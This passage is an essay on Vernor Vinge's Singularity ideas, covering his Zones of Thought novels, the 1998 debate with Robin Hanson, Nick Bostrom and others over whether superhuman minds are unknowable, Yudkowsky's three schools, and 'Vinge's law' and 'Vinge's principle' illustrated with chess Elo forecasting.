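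Ravna can follow what happens next only on a display strapped to her wrist. The Blight's fleet, almost two days away, accelerates to twenty, then thirty light-years an hour, because Countermeasure is changing the zone around it. Pham calls this a "reverse surge", like the sea drawing back before a tsunami. The Slow Zone then sweeps outwards over the Blight. Minne (2019), in *A Fire upon the Deep*, notes that the victory does significant harm to civilisation. Vinge never explains how Countermeasure moves a zone or who built it. Pham says only that some beings dislike the Blight, and that even Old One could only guess at them.

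### When progress stalls

No Powers appear in *A Deepness in the Sky*, which takes place some 30,000 years earlier. It is set entirely in the Slow Zone, where no human civilisation has ever reached a Singularity. Vinge told Lightspeed that a forecaster should also work out how a prediction might fail. He said the novel shares its background with his talk "What If the Singularity Does Not Happen?"

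In the book, humans have spread across hundreds of light-years in ships that reach about a third of the speed of light. Olson points out that their best technology is ahead of ours but still understandable. Most of their technical societies last about a thousand years. People on Earth have built high technology four times, and each time their civilisation collapsed so completely that settlers from elsewhere had to repopulate the planet. Both collapses that Vinge describes in detail result from success. In one, people keep making their systems more efficient until the systems are too complicated to control, and a failure leads to nuclear war. In the other, very efficient policing turns into tyranny.

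The novel's villains, an authoritarian society called the Emergents, don't have better machines, so they try to get more out of human minds. They enslave people by inducing a mental condition that makes them work compulsively on a single task. Olson thinks this system might be stable, which makes it a darker alternative to the cycle of collapse. Progress in the Slow Zone can stop in more than one way, and none of them makes the future unintelligible.

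Readers of the earlier book also know why progress has stopped, which the characters never learn. Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008) argues that this knowledge turns the novel into a tragedy. The SF Encyclopedia observes that the whole story takes place near the border of the Beyond, and that at the end the surviving spacefarers choose the wrong direction for their next journey. Vinge reverses Campbell's problem here. Readers understand more than anyone in the story because they have information the characters lack, and they don't need superior intelligence to use it.

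*The Children of the Sky* (2011) returns to the Tines' planet a few years after the victory over the Blight and stays there. Ravna tries to look after young refugees who grew up with better technology than she did and are now, in the words of Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), "stuck in a much lower-tech environment". The Tines are the least human minds in the book, but they aren't superhuman. A single member is an animal and a whole pack is about as intelligent as a person, so readers can watch a mind gain or lose intelligence as members join or die. Vinge told Lightspeed that he invented the zones to solve a problem, but not the Tines.

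| Work | Device | What the reader is shown |
|---|---|---|
| *Grimm's World* (1969) | A genius on a backward planet | Her effect on people who know less than the author |
| "True Names" (1981) | Temporary amplification | Humans who control much of the network, then give it up |
| *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) | Stasis | Empty cities and competing explanations |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | The zones; a human proxy | A newborn Power's thoughts, then messages and effects |
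| *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) | The Slow Zone alone | Civilisations that rise and fall without a Singularity |
| *The Children of the Sky* (2011) | Refugees stranded on a low-technology planet | Humans and packs of roughly human intelligence |

Vinge obeys Campbell's ban in most of these works and tests it in two. In "True Names" the superhuman characters are people he has already introduced, and their amplification ends before they grow too strange. The first chapter of *A Fire Upon the Deep* goes further, since the Blight was never human and is already more powerful than any person. The chapter contains no reasoning that a human author couldn't devise, so it doesn't refute Campbell, but it shows that a few pages of fast, purposeful thought can give a strong impression of a greater mind.

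Making the Blight seem so capable creates problems later in the plot. After it takes over a ship's computers with a beam of light, a reader may wonder why its fleet doesn't do the same to Ravna's ship, and Vinge noted that some might see this as an inconsistency. He also had to explain how humans could deceive a Power at all, so he gave it blind spots that its ancient enemies had planted.

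## The dispute over unknowability and the naming of Vinge's law

By 1998 the Singularity was a popular subject among people who speculated about the future, but they rarely discussed one point long enough to test it. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, wanted a closer examination, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen sent comments, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on artificial intelligence. I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky were invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to each comment, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

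Vinge noticed that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human intelligence, but in 1998 they most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Goldfish and general minds

Vinge's goldfish comparison relies on the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, and that none can understand a mind much higher up. Hanson thought this ignored what the sciences of mind had learned. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more limited ones. Humans probably became general systems when they acquired language. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems unable to understand anything abstract, whereas some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything a person explains to them in enough detail.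 Hanson therefore thought that one mind's ability to understand another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds in general.

Hanson argued that people can pick up strange ideas quickly, and gave the example of quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious work. Groups also manage systems that no single member understands, so humanity is not bound by the limits of one brain. Hanson expected the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities", as it always had, with no sharp limit on what people could foresee.

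That July, a contributor to the same list had made the related argument, in a post titled *Re: The Singularity*, that people can imitate a universal Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's model of a machine that can carry out any computation, "Unless we run out of memory." Time is also a limit. Someone working through a program by hand at one step a second would need about 32 years for a billion steps, which an ordinary computer of 1998 could do in a few seconds. That person might also follow every step without seeing why the program worked. Hanson's argument gives good reason to think that no subject is closed to humans in principle, which puts them in Mark Twain's position rather than the goldfish's, but they might not understand a subject in time for the knowledge to be useful.

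Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, kept the comparison with animals but thought people might draw some simple, correct conclusions about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them. Insects don't understand people, yet a butterfly flees from large animals, and it is right to flee from humans, who sometimes try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches do well around humans. These insects' instincts contain a crude model of the world that works for the few things they need to predict.

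The comparison remains in use despite these criticisms. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a forum post from the 2020s, replaces the goldfish with a chimpanzee. A brain about three times as large let humans do things a chimpanzee cannot understand, and the writer expects a similar gap between humans and advanced AI. Hanson's objection applies here too. If general language made the difference, a further increase in size would not necessarily have the same effect, and the post gives no reason to expect a second change as important as language.

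### Predicting from goals

In a comment reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for three separate things, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality means that technology starts to develop extremely fast, and Superintelligence means the creation of superhuman AI. Unpredictability is a point beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom agreed with much of what Vinge had written, but he was not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did.

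His main reason was that a superintelligence would have goals. People will either build the first one or become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. With its advanced technology, it could make the world fit those values. A forecaster who knew the values would therefore know roughly where events were heading without knowing any of the plans. Under what Bostrom called the "track hypothesis", the future contains tracks, one for each value that influential people might plausibly choose, and once events are on a track they follow it to the end. The value need not be worthy. A superintelligence might want only to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, although Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that.

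He thought some predictions were possible even without knowing a superintelligence's values. He expected it to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because more resources help with almost any goal. He also thought that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning should predict some of their behaviour.

This argument is weakest where it assumes that people will know the goals. Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake could leave a superintelligence with values nobody had intended, and a forecaster who relied on its makers' intentions would then mispredict its behaviour. He also accepted that people who knew its values might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best serve those values, or to imagine what it would be like to live in the result. In that sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as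 incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, though much of their behaviour might still be predictable.

Bostrom also made the practical objection that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody could tell how present actions would affect it, and there would be no reason to try to steer events. Unpredictability could be discouraging and still be true, but nobody can consistently believe in total unpredictability and also recommend a safer route. In his replies, Vinge himself called a slow transition "ever so much safer," which is a prediction about how the speed of the transition affects the outcome.

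Anders Sandberg, another commentator, had compared the claim that nobody can predict anything to a believer's "It is the Will of God", because both end inquiry. Hanson quoted this and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used his word "unknowable" to discourage analysis.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge reduced his position to two statements. Superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Vinge thought the second statement, the mild form of the unknowability claim, was still very credible.

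Vinge still supported the strong form, that superhumans would be unknowable, but only as an intuition. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, though perhaps slowly. One reason he doubted it, which Hanson quoted in a reply, was that higher technologies might allow "styles of cognition" radically different from human ones. He admitted that several of his points assumed superhumans would resemble large distributed computer systems.

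To give one "possible flavor of unknowability", Vinge attached an essay he had written in 1996 for a British science fiction convention. In it he describes how bacteria pass genes between very different types, so that a losing strain's solutions can survive in its competitors. Corporations also compete without most of the participants dying, and they grow, shrink and break up. Vinge imagined billions of linked minds competing in these ways, merging to work on a very hard problem and then separating into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size. Such a world would threaten most people's idea of a lasting self. But Vinge based it on bacteria, companies and networks, which people already understand, so the essay also supports Hanson's view that existing concepts can reach quite far.

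Vinge's opinion had been moving toward Hanson's for five or ten years. He now thought that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman might just have far more unconscious activity. Such a creature would be much like a person "but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Vinge related this to Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which treats a mind as a society of many simple agents. A superhuman's internal society would be vastly more complicated than a human's, but the top agent, which made the decisions, might not seem much deeper than a person.

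Others had similar ideas. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) imagined joining the chess champion Garry Kasparov to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him the year before. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, then go blank for a fraction of a second while the machine examined a million moves. Damien Sullivan thought companies already worked this way, because a human chief executive makes decisions that rest on more processing than any one person could do.

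A superhuman of this kind would also be easier to write. The author could describe its conscious thoughts without explaining how its intuitions arose, as Vinge had done with Norman Simmons in "Bookworm, Run!" But the author would still have to come up with good intuitions.

Vinge did not exactly rebuke the fans, but he said that he liked speculating about superhumans. He added that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow.

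Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to the question of speed. Most people would accept that minds might become very hard to imagine over the next billion years, but Vinge seemed to expect this within a few years of the first superhuman machine, because such machines could run simulations much faster than brains can. Hanson objected that human progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years without any change in brain speed, and that computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without much effect on the rate of progress. Vinge replied that the form of the world after the Singularity was "not at all specified", and ranked scenarios with a very fast transition at the top. Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

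That is a little unfair, since Vinge also claimed that the changes would be harder to understand than earlier ones. But he never said how much harder, or how anyone could measure it, so critics had little to disprove, which is partly why this mild claim survived the exchange.

### People who become superhuman

Some members of the list preferred the word "horizon" to "singularity", because a horizon moves back as the observer advances. Vinge agreed on 19 September that "horizon" would be the better word from the point of view of a person who becomes greater than human. This anticipates his later statement that the new world could be intelligible to people whose own intelligence is rising. In Marshall's interview *time will tell*, he gave the example of someone whose mind had been linked to computers, who might wake up one morning with a proof of the Riemann conjecture, an unsolved problem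 about prime numbers. The proof would seem as obvious as balancing a cheque book had a few weeks before.

Vinge still kept the word "singularity", because he doubted that the person who understood the new world would be the same person in any useful sense. A child includes the embryo it grew from, but it would be odd to call the child an enhanced embryo. Years later he told Lightspeed that he understood his own zygote as well as it had ever understood itself, but that it surely didn't understand him very well. His concession therefore doesn't help anyone who has to forecast before being amplified.

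### Three schools

The best-known label for Vinge's position comes from an essay by Yudkowsky (2007), who sorted discussions of the Singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely |
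| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could know what they would do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones | The feedback runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky listed the inventor Ray Kurzweil under the first school, Vinge under the second, and Good and himself under the third. He argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might make predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. If superhuman AI arrives before then, those predictions contradict the strong Event Horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to guess what superhuman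 minds will do. They also contradict the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which implies that progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law predicts.

Yudkowsky considered Event Horizon the original meaning of "Singularity", although the phrase attached to the 1993 essay was Stewart Brand's. His summary also makes Vinge sound more certain than he was. Its core claim is close to the mild one Vinge defended in 1998, but "absolutely unpredictable" is stronger than anything Vinge was prepared to argue for by then, even if his intuition still leaned that way.

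### "Vinge's law"

The strong claim applies Campbell's objection to forecasting. As a rule about fiction, the objection is now known as "Vinge's law". Arbital's *Vinge's Law* states it as "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors", and describes this as Yudkowsky's rephrasing. Arbital was an online encyclopedia of the mid-2010s, and Yudkowsky was its main contributor. Neither Vinge's 1987 afterword nor the 2007 essay uses the name "Vinge's law", so the name probably dates from between that essay and Arbital.

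The law differs from the 1987 passage in several ways. The word "significantly" allows for a character slightly smarter than the author, which Campbell's letter did not. In the passage, Vinge drew a practical lesson about where to put a superhuman in a story and did not call it a law. He then moved from fiction to history, writing that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could. That comparison is about foresight, while his later one with the goldfish is about understanding. The law leaves out both comparisons and keeps only the rule for writers, which Vinge had learned from Campbell, so "Campbell's law" would be at least as fair a name.

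Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters describes three ways to get round the law, up to a point:

- The author can plant what the character will need in earlier chapters. The character then seems to improvise a solution that the author prepared long before.
- The author can choose only puzzles that the character is able to solve, while the character appears to cope with whatever happens.
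- The author can decide that a plan which sounds brilliant will work. In real life, many such plans fail.

All three depend on the author's control over the fictional world. They let a character show more intelligence than the author used in writing the scene, but Yudkowsky warns that the author still can't get something for nothing. The science fiction writer Larry Niven similarly observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months to compose, yet he still found superhuman characters very hard to write. Working slowly helps an author imitate only what Vinge's 1993 essay calls weak superhumanity.

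An author can also change the setting. In 1998 Yudkowsky listed reasons why humans and superintelligences might share a world, or a novel. The superintelligences might escape the universe at once and leave it to humans, or conclude that nothing has any value and stop acting. He included the Zones of Thought, which he rated "Not plausible" outside fiction, and suggested for fun that they might be the body of one enormous intelligence that uses up whatever thought is made of. Vinge similarly wrote in his replies that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as a mind and might take it for a force of nature, and he gave the Zones as his example.

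### What chess shows

"Vinge's principle", the law's counterpart outside fiction, is that nobody can exactly predict the actions of an agent smarter than themselves, though they may be able to predict that it will achieve its goals. The principle doesn't apply to very simple tasks. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can work out all of a superintelligence's sensible moves and force a draw. *What is Vinge's principle?* restricts the principle to "rich" domains, which include any in which people keep discovering better strategies.

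Chess is one of these. If a weak player could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, they could play those moves themselves and do as well as Deep Blue, so they would not be weak. Some moves are easy to guess, such as an obvious recapture, but a weaker player can't predict them all. Running a copy of the program doesn't remove this limit, because the copy would be working out the moves.

The result is much easier to forecast than the moves. Chess organisations use Elo ratings, which they calculate from players' past results. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

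1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a 400-point advantage this gives 1/(1 + 10^(−1)) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. In a match of 100 games, the stronger player should therefore score about 91 points. If the games are independent, the total will usually be within about six points of that. Someone who barely knows the rules can make this forecast without predicting a single move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a chess program improves, observers become "more sure of the game's final outcome" and less sure of its next move.

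The strong Event Horizon claim therefore goes wrong at its last step. People can't predict in detail what a smarter mind will do, but it doesn't follow that they can predict nothing about the future it creates.

Arbital applies the same reasoning to an agent that builds a smarter successor. The builder has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do, so it can't check each action in advance. It has to rely on general statements that cover all of the successor's actions, such as a proof that it will take no action of a certain kind.

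Chess makes forecasting easy in ways that the real future may not. Both players want to win, and the rules define what counts as winning and which moves are allowed. The ratings summarise many earlier games against opponents of known strength. A new superhuman mind would have no such record, and its builders might be mistaken about its goal. Nobody can list all the actions it could take, since it may discover technologies that no human has thought of.

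Even in chess, someone who is confident that the stronger player will win cannot predict which pieces will be left on the board at the end, or where they will stand. Vinge was asking the corresponding question about the future. People who know that a superintelligence will get what it wants can predict little about what their world will look like unless they also know what it wants, and perhaps not much even then.
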